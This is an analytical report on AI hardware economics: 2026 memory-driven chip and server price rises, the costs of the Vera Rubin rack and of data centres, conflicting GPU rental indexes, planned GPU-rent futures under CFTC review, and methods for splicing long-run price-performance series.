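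The effect of memory costs on a chip's price depends on how NVIDIA passes them on. At a 75% margin, production costs are a quarter of the price, so memory, at 63% of those costs, makes up about 16% of the price. A doubling of memory prices would raise the chip's price by about 16% if NVIDIA added only the extra dollars it paid, or by 63% if it kept its margin at 75%.

The H200 has 61 gigabytes more memory than the H100 but does arithmetic no faster. The extra memory costs NVIDIA roughly $1,000, and Epoch AI calculates that it would add about $4,000 to the chip's price at NVIDIA's usual margin. A price index based on peak performance would count that addition as a pure price increase.

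### Price rises in 2026

Contract prices for conventional DRAM, the working memory of ordinary computers, rose 90–95% in the first quarter of 2026, according to *Nvidia reportedly warns biggest customers of 15% price hikes on AI servers*, from Tom's Hardware. Analysts expected them to rise another 58–63% in the second quarter, which would triple the price in six months.

Demand for AI chips caused part of the memory shortage. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) takes about four times as much wafer area to make as the same amount of ordinary memory, so the supply of ordinary memory shrank when manufacturers shifted production to HBM. AI servers need both kinds. HBM prices rose more slowly at first. Samsung and SK Hynix raised their 2026 prices for HBM3E, the type used on Blackwell chips, by close to 20%.

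By mid-2026, the shortage had pushed up the prices of NVIDIA servers and made them hard for cloud companies to predict, according to The Information. Ford and King (2026) reported on 22 August, in *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%*, that prices for servers shipping from early 2027 would rise by more than 15% in many cases. Two days later, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Prices to Rise 17%, Starcloud CEO on Orbital Data Centers* (2026) put the increase at 17%.

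The increases apply to both Blackwell systems and the next generation, Vera Rubin, and depend on how much memory a system has. The Straits Times' *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* adds that the news came from companies that build servers for large data-centre operators, and that NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment. The figures are press reports of future server prices and don't show what buyers paid for chips in 2026.

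A 17% price increase cuts performance per dollar by about 15%. At the index's growth rate of 49% a year, that would undo nearly five months of progress. This would matter for forecasts, but the loss would be much smaller than the gain from a typical new generation of chips.

Some posted prices rose much more. NVIDIA's US online store listed the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell graphics card, at about $8,565 when it launched in March 2025, $13,250 at one point in 2026 and $16,000 by August of that year (The New Indian Express). The card's speed stayed the same, so its performance per dollar fell by 46%, before adjusting for inflation.

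Hashrate Index's *Introducing The AI Hardware Price Index* gives 2026 asking prices for complete servers with eight GPUs. The median was $40,555 per GPU for a new H100 server and $68,035 for a B300 server. The highest asking price for each was about 1.7 times the lowest, and nobody knows how many servers sold at these prices. Still, the H100 median is above the roughly $35,000 that Epoch AI found in earlier listings, which suggests that H100 prices were no longer falling.

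### The price of Vera Rubin

NVIDIA sells Vera Rubin mainly as a rack called the VR200 NVL72, which contains 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera processors. The rack has no official price, but NVIDIA's revenue from Vera Rubin was nearly $20 billion in the first quarter of production shipments, which ended in October 2026.

In May 2026, the investment bank Morgan Stanley estimated that a large cloud company would pay about $7.8 million for Nvidia's latest AI rack, compared with about $4 million for a GB300 rack (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million*). Memory makes up about $2 million of the $7.8 million.

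Analysts at the research firm Bernstein considered this too low and put the rack at $9.1 million, including $3.2 million for memory and storage, as 卜 reported in *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. The main disagreement is over the price of HBM, which the analysts expect to rise from $16.60 per gigabyte to about $53 by 2027, when NVIDIA ships the racks in large numbers.

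Bernstein also gives the rack 3.5 times the 8-bit speed of a Blackwell rack. Compared with a $4 million GB300 rack, performance per dollar is then:

- at $7.8 million, 3.5 ÷ (7.8 ÷ 4) = 1.8 times as high;
- at $9.1 million, 3.5 ÷ (9.1 ÷ 4) = 1.5 times as high.

GB300 chips began shipping in mid-2025, about 15 months before Vera Rubin. A 1.8-fold gain over those 15 months would be faster than the trend of 49% a year. Bernstein's price is for 2027 deliveries, so its smaller gain is spread over a longer period and comes to about 30% a year. Whether Vera Rubin keeps up with the trend therefore depends on future memory prices.

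The gain in performance per dollar looks larger for the chip alone. Bernstein estimates $55,000 per GPU plus about $15,000 for its HBM, or about $70,000 in total. That is 1.6 times Epoch AI's estimate for the GB300, and the chip is 3.5 times as fast, so performance per dollar rises by a factor of about 2.1. For whole racks it rises by a factor of only 1.5, because storage, networking and other memory have also become more expensive.

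Comparisons between racks also need to adjust for quality. According to TechNews' *記憶體太貴了！輝達正降低 Vera Rubin NV72 機櫃平台記憶體容量減少成本* (2026), the brokerage GF Securities found that NVIDIA was reducing the memory in Vera Rubin racks to save money. If the price of a rack falls as a result, its peak performance per dollar will rise, although some workloads will run more slowly.

### The rest of the bill

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimated that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion upfront and $0.9 billion a year to run. A gigawatt here is the power capacity of the computing equipment, excluding cooling. The estimate is for a large US cloud company that fills the building with GB200 racks.

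To combine upfront and yearly costs, Epoch AI multiplies each upfront cost by a capital recovery factor. This is the yearly payment that would pay back one dollar, with interest, over the life of the equipment:

capital recovery factor = *r* ÷ [1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*]

where *r* is the yearly cost of capital and *n* the life in years. Epoch AI uses 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for buildings. For example, a cost of capital of 6.5% and a life of five years give 0.24.

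The total is about $8.5 billion a year. Servers account for 60% of that, and running costs for only about a tenth, or $0.9 billion. Electricity, at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, makes up roughly $0.6 billion of the running costs.

We can use these figures to compare the price of the chips with the full bill. A GB200 costs about $37,000, while a GB200 rack costs at least $44,000 per GPU, so the chips account for up to 84% of the server cost. Since servers are 60% of the total, chips make up about half of it (0.84 × 0.60 = 0.50). Counting everything therefore roughly halves the FLOP per dollar:

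| Costs included | Cost per GPU-hour | FLOP per dollar at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| GB200 chip, with interest | $1.01 | 3.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Whole data centre | about $2.00 | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ |

The calculation uses a peak 16-bit speed of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and assumes the chip runs all year. When the cost of the whole data centre is included, the GB200 gives about as many FLOP per dollar as the H100 did in the earlier example, which counted only the price of the chip. Leaving out the other data centre costs therefore causes about as large an error as using the wrong generation of chip.

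Upfront spending presents the same problem. About $18 billion of the $38 billion pays for chips, roughly 480,000 of them. A forecaster who divides the full $38 billion by the price of a chip would get more than a million chips.

How long the equipment lasts affects the yearly cost more than the electricity price does. Epoch AI calculates that the yearly cost would be $13 billion if servers and networking lasted three years and $7 billion if they lasted seven. FLOP per dollar would be about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ in the three-year case and 2.2 × 10¹⁸ in the seven-year case.

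Other estimates of the upfront cost are higher. An earlier one from Epoch AI is $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing equipment. That is equivalent to about $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power, which also covers cooling and other overheads. When a company announces a one-gigawatt data centre, a forecaster needs to know whether the gigawatt refers to server power or total facility power.

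Bernstein estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $40.5 billion with Blackwell chips and $47.3 billion with Vera Rubin, an increase of 17%. The Vera Rubin figure includes about $15 billion for land, buildings, power and cooling. If those cost the same for Blackwell, the remaining $25.5 billion of the Blackwell figure would buy about 6,400 racks at $4 million each. Bernstein expects a gigawatt to support 3,557 Vera Rubin racks, which would do as much 8-bit work as about 12,400 Blackwell racks.

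Computing power per gigawatt would then rise by a factor of 1.95, and computing power per upfront dollar by a factor of about 1.7. The gain per dollar is slightly more than the 1.5 for the racks alone because the new racks provide more computing power with the same buildings and power supply.

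## Rental prices for GPU time

GPU rental prices and chip prices can move in opposite directions. In 2026, new chips offered more performance for their purchase price than older ones, yet rental prices for the A100, H100, H200 and B200 all rose between January and October.

Rents are also hard to observe. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, describes compute pricing as fragmented and opaque because most deals are private, according to Mondaq's *CFTC Seeks Comment On Listing Of Compute Derivatives* (2026). Each rental index publisher sees only part of the market, and two indexes for the same chip can differ by a dollar an hour or more.

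### Why indexes for the same chip disagree

On 16 October 2026, the index of completed H100 rentals used in the earlier example was $2.74 an hour, but the median advertised rate that week was $3.53, 29% higher, according to EconoTimes. At 40% utilisation, a dollar buys 4.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP at the advertised rate, compared with 5.2 × 10¹⁷ at the index rate.

The transaction index covers only specialist clouds, whose main business is renting out GPUs, and it gives more weight to larger rentals. The advertised median comes from 34 providers' 36 listings for on-demand rentals, which require no long commitment. An expensive listing counts as much as a cheap one, even if nobody rents at that price, and large customers can often negotiate a lower rate.

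Advertised rates are the easiest to collect. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks them for 17 GPU models at 75 providers. For each model, it takes the median of each provider's weekly prices and then the median across providers. Prices for the same model can vary widely. On 5 November 2026, on-demand listings for the H200 ranged from $2.09 an hour at Beam to $13.78 at Microsoft Azure, partly because the listings included different configurations.

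Many advertised GPUs may not be available. Providers marked only 30% of H100 listings and 15% of B200 listings as in stock, though the status of others was unknown. List prices also react slowly to changes in demand. According to SemiAnalysis, most providers set a fixed on-demand price and let the share of rented machines vary. They change the price only when too many machines stand idle or none are left, so list prices stay flat for months and then jump.

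A change in the mix of chips can look like a change in price. Sarı's median for the newest group of GPUs rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. But two of the group's four chips, the B300 and the RTX 5090, were not on the market in 2024, so much of the increase may come from their addition.

Invoices show what customers paid. YipitData's *July 2026* (2026) draws on more than $20 billion of yearly cloud spending, including over 9% of spending at Amazon's cloud division and 6% at Azure. It puts Azure's price at just under $1.50 per GPU-hour in mid-2026. That figure isn't for a particular chip and may include older, cheaper GPUs, so it isn't comparable with an H100 index.

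The length of the contract matters as much as the type of evidence. Spot rentals, which the provider can interrupt, cost about 46% less than on-demand ones for the group of GPUs that includes the H100, according to Sarı. Reserving an H100 for a fixed period costs $3.26 an hour, compared with $3.92 on demand. A B300 costs $5.02 reserved and $9.32 on demand. Different providers offer reserved and on-demand rentals, so these gaps don't measure any one provider's discount.

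### How SemiAnalysis, Silicon Data and Ornn collect prices

SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 cloud companies, buyers and sellers every month about prices for one-year H100 contracts. It reports the range from the 25th to the 75th percentile and checks it against actual deals, including some it arranged itself. One-year contract prices respond quickly to shortages because smaller customers and large ones that need extra capacity use these contracts.

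SemiAnalysis's separate composite index updates every hour. Each provider contributes at most one price, and large clouds count for more than specialists and marketplaces. To keep errors out, the firm rejects implausible jumps and temporarily reuses a provider's last price when a new one is missing. For the H100, the firm also blends in the survey results gradually. These safeguards make the index less erratic but may delay its response to real market changes.

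Silicon Data, backed by the trading firm DRW, publishes daily indexes of on-demand rents, according to CME Group (2026). Ornn's index reflects transactions, and The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* (2026) cites it as a measure of spot prices. The three publishers therefore track different markets. In a shortage, the spot price can double within weeks while a list price stays the same.

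None of these public measures focuses on the contracts that matter most for the largest training runs. AI laboratories often rent whole clusters for four or five years, typically drawing 50 or 100 megawatts, enough for roughly 24,000 or 48,000 GB300s. SemiAnalysis tracks the terms of those deals for paying clients. A forecaster who uses a public H100 index for such a laboratory assumes that its rent follows the rents of much smaller customers.

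### The H100 from 2023 to 2026

The longest public record of H100 rental prices comes from SemiAnalysis. The table shows the range for one-year contracts, its midpoint and the composite index, all in current dollars per GPU-hour.

| Period | One-year contract | Midpoint | Composite index |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 | $3.05 | no figure |
| Second half of 2023 | $2.65–3.30 | $2.98 | $6.62 |
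| Q2 2024 | $2.20–2.50 | $2.35 | $4.77 |
| Q4 2024 | $1.90–2.10 | $2.00 | $3.91 |
| Q2 2025 | $1.80–2.10 | $1.95 | $3.34 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $1.70 | $2.84 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $1.78 | $2.82 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | $2.35 | $2.80 |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | $2.40 | no figure |

The one-year rent fell 44%, from $3.05 in early 2023 to $1.70 in October 2025. It then rose 38% to $2.35 in March 2026, the same as in the second quarter of 2024. At 40% utilisation, a dollar bought 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in early 2023, 8.4 × 10¹⁷ in October 2025 and 5.9 × 10¹⁷ in April 2026.

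The composite index did not show the rise. It fell by 1% between October 2025 and March 2026, probably because of the weight it gives to large clouds, whose prices change slowly. By February, on-demand H100s had sold out, so new customers could not rent them at the on-demand price. A forecaster relying on the index would have concluded that rents had stopped falling, even though new one-year contracts already cost over a third more.

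Rents seem to have risen further after April. The transaction index was $2.74 in mid-October, up 4.6% from a month earlier. But the index and the one-year survey measure different things, so the gap between the survey's $2.40 and the index's $2.74 may not be a real increase.

In Mint's *Indian AI startups face margin squeeze*, an executive at the Indian cloud company Neysa says customers renewing one-year H100 contracts are paying 50–70% more. Applying that increase to SemiAnalysis' midpoint of about $1.73 for December 2025 would give a new rent of $2.59 to $2.93. This is close to the October transaction price, but the 50–70% figure comes from one seller, and Indian rents may differ.

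### Why an old chip can become dearer

Before late 2025, most people in the industry expected H100 rents to fall considerably once the faster Blackwell chips arrived. Rents rose instead because demand grew faster than operators could add GPUs. SemiAnalysis attributes the growth in demand partly to AI agents, which carry out long sequences of steps, and to image and video generation.

GPU rental prices move with demand in the short run because adding GPUs takes months. An operator has to order servers and find a building with enough power. In early 2026, customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September.

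Suppose operators have 100,000 H100s to rent out, and customers want 90,000 of them at $2 an hour. Operators with idle chips will cut their prices, because any rent above the running costs is better than none. If demand at $2 then rises to 130,000, the rent will go up until customers no longer want the extra 30,000. What the operators paid for the chips doesn't affect the rent in either case.

The rent of a new chip also affects the rent of an old one. An H100 does 16-bit arithmetic about 45% as fast as a B200, so a customer who needs only arithmetic should be willing to pay up to 45% of the B200's rent for an H100. That limit is $1.04 an hour if a B200 rents for $2.31, and $2.23 if it rents for $4.95. Customers may pay more if they can't get a B200, or if their software already runs well on H100s.

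AI laboratories made the shortage worse for everyone else by renewing their leases on H100s and H200s, which kept those chips off the market. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the same rate they had agreed to two or three years earlier. Higher memory costs also made servers more expensive, so some operators postponed or abandoned new clusters.

Operators can also raise the cost of renting by requiring longer contracts, which an index of hourly prices doesn't count. CoreWeave, a large specialist cloud, raised its prices by more than 20% towards the end of 2025 and began requiring smaller customers to sign for three years instead of one, according to The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal. A customer who wants GPUs for a single training run then has to pay for two more years or find someone to take over the lease.

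### H200, B200 and A100 rents

Rents for newer chips rose faster than those for the H100. Between January and October 2026, rents rose 35% for the H100, 160% for the H200 and 120% for the B200, according to an Andreessen Horowitz chart reported by Asianet Newsable. The chart uses Ornn's data, so it does not independently confirm Ornn's index.

The investor Tunguz uses the same index to show the B200's rent rising 114% in about six weeks, from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 in late April. The Decoder quotes the index at $2.75 for a Blackwell chip around mid-February. If that chip was also the B200, its rent fell before it rose, and the increase from mid-February was only 80%.

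Tunguz links the jumps in price to the launches of new AI models, pointing out that each major launch since September 2025 came before or during a jump. But AI companies release major models so often that almost any jump would have had a launch shortly before it. Demand for those models may well have raised rental prices, though the timing alone is weak evidence that it did.

The table shows late-2026 rents for the four main chips.

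| Chip | Rent per GPU-hour | Date in 2026 | Type of price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | $1.94 | 2 November | advertised, on-demand | Sarı |
| H100 | $2.74 | 16 October | completed rentals | EconoTimes |
| H100 | $3.92 | 2 November | advertised, on-demand | Sarı |
| H200 | $4.61 | 2 November | advertised, on-demand | Sarı |
| H200 | $6.53 | late in the year | transactions | Ornn |
| B200 | $7.99 | 2 November | advertised, on-demand | Sarı |
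| B200 | $9.52 | 28 November | implied rental price | EconoTimes |

Ornn's H200 price comes from Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*, and the higher B200 price comes from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

The advertised price of the H100 is higher than its transaction price, as one would expect if customers negotiate, but the H200's transaction price is 42% higher than its advertised price. The different dates of the prices may explain some of this gap. List prices may also have lagged the market, since a provider with no H200s left has little reason to update its listing.

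In November, some rents began to fall. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported at the end of the month that a surplus had built up within weeks. HeadTopics' *NVIDIA製AI半導体の売れ残り発生、レンタル価格30-40%下落で市場変化*, a second-hand account, said some long-term rents had dropped by 30–40%. But tradingcenter.it's *Nvidia, noleggi GPU in calo del 10% secondo SemiAnalysis* reported that SemiAnalysis had found an average decline of 10% during November for contracts on the B300 and GB300.

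In the week to 28 November, the implied price of a B300 fell by 5.7% to $10.85, but the price of a B200 rose by 4.7%, and H100 and H200 prices also rose.

SpaceX, which rents out GPUs from its own data centres, cut its price for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, according to Sen. The lower price was closer to what its largest customers already paid. SpaceX also needed a new customer for about 50,000 H200s because Anthropic had decided not to renew its lease.

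Elon Musk, the chief executive of SpaceX, said that prices were falling for groups of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs but rising significantly for large, well-connected clusters. The second claim matters for forecasts because the biggest training runs need such clusters. But Musk's statement is not enough to establish a trend. His company sells this capacity, and it was offering the 50,000 H200s for about 23% less than Ornn's transaction price, though this one offer doesn't refute him because the H200 is an older chip.

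### Is the newer chip cheaper per operation?

Dividing a chip's rental price by its peak speed gives the cost per operation. A comparison between chips should use prices from one index on one day, so that differences in method don't distort the result. The table uses Sarı's median on-demand prices for 2 November 2026 and each chip's peak speed for dense 16-bit operations.

| Chip | Rent per hour | Peak speed, FLOP/s | Cost of 10¹⁸ operations at peak speed | FLOP per dollar at 40% utilisation |
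|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | $1.94 | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ | $1.74 | 2.3 × 10¹⁷ |
| H100 | $3.92 | 9.9 × 10¹⁴ | $1.10 | 3.6 × 10¹⁷ |
| H200 | $4.61 | 9.9 × 10¹⁴ | $1.29 | 3.1 × 10¹⁷ |
| B200 | $7.99 | 2.2 × 10¹⁵ | $1.01 | 4.0 × 10¹⁷ |

Renting an H100 costs $3.92 ÷ (9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) = $1.10 per 10¹⁸ operations. The B200 costs about twice as much to rent but is 2.2 times as fast, so each operation is 8% cheaper. If the B200's rent rose above $8.71 an hour, the H100 would be cheaper per operation.

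An 8% difference is too small to be sure which chip offers better value. The two medians come from different sets of providers, and a slightly different mix of listings could reverse the order. Utilisation may also differ between the chips. The A100 has the lowest hourly rent but is clearly the most expensive per operation.

The H200 costs 18% more to rent than the H100, presumably because its memory is larger and faster. It may still be cheaper for customers whose models need that memory.

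Earlier in 2026, the B200 had a much larger advantage. Tunguz gives the difference between B200 and H200 rents on Ornn's index, from which we can calculate the H200's rent. In early March, the H200 rented for $2.03 and the B200 for $2.31, so an operation was 49% cheaper on the B200. By late April, the H200 rented for $3.15 and the B200 for $4.95, and the advantage had shrunk to 29%. The cost of an operation rose on both chips, and more than doubled on the B200.

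Renters can miss out on hardware progress when B200s are scarce, because the owners can charge for most of the improvement. At Epoch AI's purchase prices, the GB200, which is closely related to the B200, offers 1.76 times the H100's performance per dollar. At November rental prices, a customer who switched from the H100 to the B200 gained only about 9% more operations per dollar.

### The planned futures contracts

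In May 2026, CME Group, which runs several of the world's largest futures exchanges, announced that it would offer futures on GPU rents. A futures contract lets two parties agree now on a price for a later date. The CME contracts use Silicon Data's indexes for the H100 and B200, and each represents one month's rent of one chip, according to CME Group. Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), a rival operator, plans contracts that use Ornn's data.

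At $2.74 an hour, renting an H100 for a month costs about $2,000. Suppose a developer plans to rent 10,000 H100s for three months. It could buy 30,000 futures contracts at $3.00 an hour, one per chip per month. If the index then averages $3.60, the developer pays about $13 million more in rent than it would have at $3.00, but receives the same amount from the futures. If the index averages $2.40, it saves $13 million on rent and loses it on the futures.

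Hedging with futures works only if the developer's own rent follows the index. Between October 2025 and March 2026, rents for one-year H100 contracts in SemiAnalysis' survey rose by 38%, while SemiAnalysis' composite index fell by 1%. Futures on the composite would not have protected a company negotiating a new one-year contract. The same mismatch could arise with the CME contracts, because Silicon Data tracks on-demand rents.

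CME planned to start trading contracts on Nvidia GPU rentals on 5 October 2026, subject to regulatory review. *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October* (Dina, 2026) reported that the contracts would give AI compute its first public reference price. On 19 August, the CFTC asked for comments on how exchanges should handle such contracts.

US law requires the price used to settle a futures contract to be reliable, public and timely, and to come from a market with enough trading. According to Mondaq, the CFTC questioned whether compute was standardised and liquid enough. The wide range of prices for the H200 supports that concern. If an index is based on only a few deals, a trader could also profit by arranging some at unusual prices.

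*CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026) reported that CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, objected to the long review because Kalshi, a prediction market, already offered a similar product. In September, The Information's *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* reported that CME would not have approval in time for an early October launch.

The comment period ended on 20 October. Ornn argued in its submission that the CFTC could apply existing rules to compute (Lai 2026, *Ornn AI calls for existing CFTC framework to regulate compute derivatives*). By 29 October, the CFTC had received more than 100 responses and was still considering its approach, while the exchanges prepared to launch (Srinivasan 2026, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*).

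In December, S&P Global Energy also introduced daily reference prices for renting H100, H200, B200 and B300 GPUs under its Platts brand, which publishes benchmark prices for oil, gas and other commodities. They cover on-demand and interruptible rentals in the United States. Platts averages prices from specialist cloud providers and plans to add forward prices, according to Interfax's *Platts начнет публиковать индикаторы стоимости вычислительных мощностей для ИИ*.

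### What a forward price can tell a forecaster

A forward price is a price that people agree on today for a later date. It has two parts:

forward price = expected future rent + risk premium

The risk premium is the extra amount that buyers pay for certainty. It can be negative if sellers are more anxious than buyers to fix a price.

Nobody can store an hour of GPU time, so the forward rent can be far above or below the current rent. For a commodity that traders can store, such as oil, the forward price stays close to today's price plus the cost of storage. If it were much higher, traders would buy oil now, store it and sell it later. The forward rent for GPU time is therefore more informative about what the market expects than the forward price of a storable commodity.

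SpaceX privately offered H200s at around $5 an hour for delivery in early 2027. Ornn's price for current rentals was $6.53 an hour, so the offer suggests that SpaceX expected rental prices to fall. The lower price may also reflect a discount for a very large customer.

Silicon Data began publishing estimates of forward rents in April 2026, before any CME futures existed. The estimates are meant to show what the market expects on-demand GPUs to cost in future. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that long contracts sometimes cost more than on-demand rentals because companies will pay extra to be sure of getting hardware. A forecaster who treated all of that extra cost as an expected rise in rents would overestimate future prices.

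A forward price is most directly useful for forecasting how much compute a fixed budget will buy over the next year or so. For example, a forward rent of $3.00 per hour for an H100 corresponds to 4.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar at 40% utilisation. If the B200 also has a forward price, the forecaster can compare the two chips' expected prices per operation.

Forward prices are much less useful for a forecast of training compute in 2030. By then the H100 will be eight years old, and developers will probably train their largest models on chips that nobody can rent today. A contract on H100 rents gives no information about how fast those chips will be or what they will cost. Trading in the contract is also likely to dwindle as customers move to newer chips, because the index is reliable only if enough H100s are being rented.

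## Joining the sources into one long series

Anyone who wants a single series from the first electronic computers to today's AI chips has to assemble it from several sources. In 2026 Epoch AI compared the falling price of AI with the prices of earlier technologies, but its figures for computing stopped in 2001, according to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*. Researchers have collected data for later years, but they used different units and different kinds of price.

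| Source | Years | Unit | Type of price | Machines | Public access | Main defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | 1850–2006 | power relative to hand calculation | cost of using a whole machine | 253 | 2002 appendix lists machines and costs | early data unreliable |
| BEA and BLS indexes | from 1969 | percentage change | quality-adjusted prices | varies | free | no price level, no AI chips |
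| Coyle and Hampton | 1998–2022 | SPEC score | processor release price | 299 with prices on one test | some data only on request | few prices, many servers |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 2006–2021 | FP32 FLOP/s | launch price | 470 | free | stops before the H100 |
| Our World in Data | from 2008 | FP32 FLOP/s | launch price | 51 | open licence | omits Tensor Cores and TPUs |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 2007–2025 | FLOP/s by format | launch price | 68 with prices | paper free to read | NVIDIA only |
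| Epoch AI, sales-weighted | 2023–2025 | bit-operations per second | estimated purchase price | 24 | open licence | one price for most chips |
| SemiAnalysis survey | 2023–2026 | dollars per GPU-hour | one-year rent | H100 only | summary free | excludes the largest deals |
| Sarı | from 2024 | dollars per GPU-hour | advertised rent | 17 | medians free | not what customers pay |

A new dataset should start from individual machines where possible, because nobody can convert a published trend line to another number format. For AI chips, the best starting point is Epoch AI's hardware database, which covers more than 180 accelerators (Epoch AI, *AI chips*). Epoch AI takes speeds from manufacturers' data sheets and release prices from news reports and price archives. When it finds no figure, it leaves the field empty rather than guessing.

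### What each record needs

The table shows the fields a record needs, filled in for the H100.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Machine | NVIDIA H100 |
| Year it went on sale | 2022 |
| Year of the price | 2025 |
| Peak speed without sparsity, FLOP/s | FP32: 6.7 × 10¹³; 16-bit: 9.9 × 10¹⁴; FP8: 2.0 × 10¹⁵ |
| Memory | 80 gigabytes, 3.35 trillion bytes per second |
| Price | $26,000 |
| Range | $22,000–30,000 |
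| Currency year | 2025 |
| Type of price | estimated purchase price |
| What the price covers | chip module, without the server |
| Source | Epoch AI |

The price needs its own date because it can change while a machine is on sale. Dates can also mean different things in different sources. Coyle and Hampton matched SPEC scores to PassMark prices by year, but SPEC dates a machine from when all its parts, including memory, were available, while PassMark dates only the processor.

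They had a similar difficulty with machines that contain several processors, so they multiplied the price of one processor by the number in the machine. They think this probably overstates the cost. A field recording what each price covers would let a later user find and correct these records.

Prices should stay in the dollars that people paid until the last step, when they are adjusted for inflation. The published series use constant dollars of different years, which only rescales them, but they also use different deflators, which changes their growth rates. Coyle and Hampton, for example, use the GDP deflator, which covers everything an economy produces, rather than a consumer price index.

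When two sources disagree about a price, each should have its own record, because an average hides how far apart they were. Coyle and Hampton removed outliers, which were often systems with hundreds of chips, and found that their main conclusions also held with the outliers included. Flagging outliers in the records would let other researchers repeat that check.

Epoch AI's *AI chip production* gives a central estimate of the number of chips sold, with 5th and 95th percentiles, a source link and notes. The long series could record prices the same way. For example, the H100's price range of $22,000 to $30,000 puts its 16-bit price-performance between 3.3 × 10¹⁰ and 4.5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar.

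When only a price range is available, Epoch AI uses the geometric mean, which is the square root of the product of the low and high prices. This gives $25,700 for the H100. The geometric mean suits this data because researchers fit price-performance trends on a logarithmic scale, where this mean lies halfway between the two prices.

### How a splice works

Splicing two series means multiplying the newer one by the ratio of the older to the newer in the years that both cover. In this invented example, both series measure operations per dollar, and the older one ends in 2002.

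| Year | Older series | Newer series | Older ÷ newer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 100 | 500 | 0.200 |
| 2001 | 180 | 800 | 0.225 |
| 2002 | 330 | 1,320 | 0.250 |
| 2010 | – | 20,000 | – |

The geometric mean of the three ratios is 0.224, so the value for 2010 on the older scale is 20,000 × 0.224 = 4,480. The ratio for 2000 alone would give 4,000, and the ratio for 2002 alone would give 5,000. The ratio rises by 25% between 2000 and 2002, which suggests that the series don't measure the same thing.

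If the ratio used to scale the newer series is 25% too high, every value after the join is also 25% too high. Scaling the older series to match the newer one would instead put the error in all the earlier values. For forecasting, it makes sense to leave the newest series in its own units and scale the older ones, so that mistakes in old joins do not affect today's price.

An error at a join affects only growth rates measured across it. If a join is wrong by a factor of two, the average growth rate is off by about 7% a year over a ten-year period that includes the join, but by only about 0.9% a year over 80 years.

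Errors also accumulate when a series has several joins. Suppose there are three joins, and each could be wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the errors are independent, the typical error from one end to the other is a factor of about 2. If they all go in the same direction, it is 1.5³, or about 3.4.

### The joins available

Nordhaus's series for whole computers ends in 2006, and Coyle and Hampton's performance data for processors start in 1998, so they overlap for about eight years. Coyle and Hampton warn that the two are not directly comparable, because the prices of processors and complete computers may follow different trends. Nordhaus's later data are also mostly for personal computers, while Coyle and Hampton's come from SPEC, which companies mainly use to test high-end servers. Splicing the two series would make them agree on average between 1998 and 2006, but it could not correct for continuing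 changes in the processor's share of a computer's price.

**Processors to GPUs.** The two series overlap from 2006 to 2022 but have no common unit, since the processor series uses SPEC scores and the GPU series uses peak FLOP/s. GPUs also offered far more FLOP/s per dollar. The 2002 Dell in Nordhaus's appendix did just under a billion FLOP/s by his conversion, or about 440,000 FLOP/s per dollar in 2024 prices. If whole computers had kept improving at his latest rate of 84% a year, they would have reached about 17 million FLOP/s per dollar by 2008. NVIDIA's GTX 280, a graphics card from that year, offered roughly 500 million, or about 30 times as much.

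Part of this factor of 30 is a real gain, which AI developers received when they moved their training from processors to GPUs. A factor of almost 4 comes from pricing one part instead of a whole computer, if the $218 processor in an $809 Dell is typical. Some of the rest comes from comparing a GPU's peak speed with a computer's benchmark score. Splicing the series in 2008 would remove the real gain too, and joining the raw figures would count the whole factor as progress, so the dataset should show the size of the gap and let users decide how much of it to keep.

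The strongest join is between launch-price series and sales-weighted price series, because the A100, H100 and other chips appear in both. A researcher who has each chip's speed and price can calculate both series in the same number format, without a scaling factor. The remaining difference comes from the type of price and from how many of each chip buyers bought.

Purchase prices and rents are both available for the H100 from 2023, but the ratio between them changes too much to join them into one series. In the first half of 2023, an H100 cost the same as 9,800 hours of rent at the one-year contract rate ($30,000 ÷ $3.05 per hour). By October 2025, it cost the same as 15,300 hours ($26,000 ÷ $1.70 per hour). If someone used the April 2026 rent of $2.40 per hour to extend the series of purchase prices, the 2023 ratio would imply that an H100 cost $23,600, and the 2025 ratio would imply $36,700.

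### From the P100 to the GB300

The choice of unit can matter even more than an error at a join. Epoch AI compares NVIDIA's 2016 P100 with its 2025 GB300. In constant dollars, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much and performs roughly 200 times as many bit-operations per second, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance in that unit.

FP32 gives a completely different answer. NVIDIA lists 10.6 trillion FLOP/s for the P100 and about 80 trillion for each GPU in a GB300 rack, a gain of 7.5 times. Dividing by the same price ratio gives:

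7.5 ÷ 5.5 = 1.4

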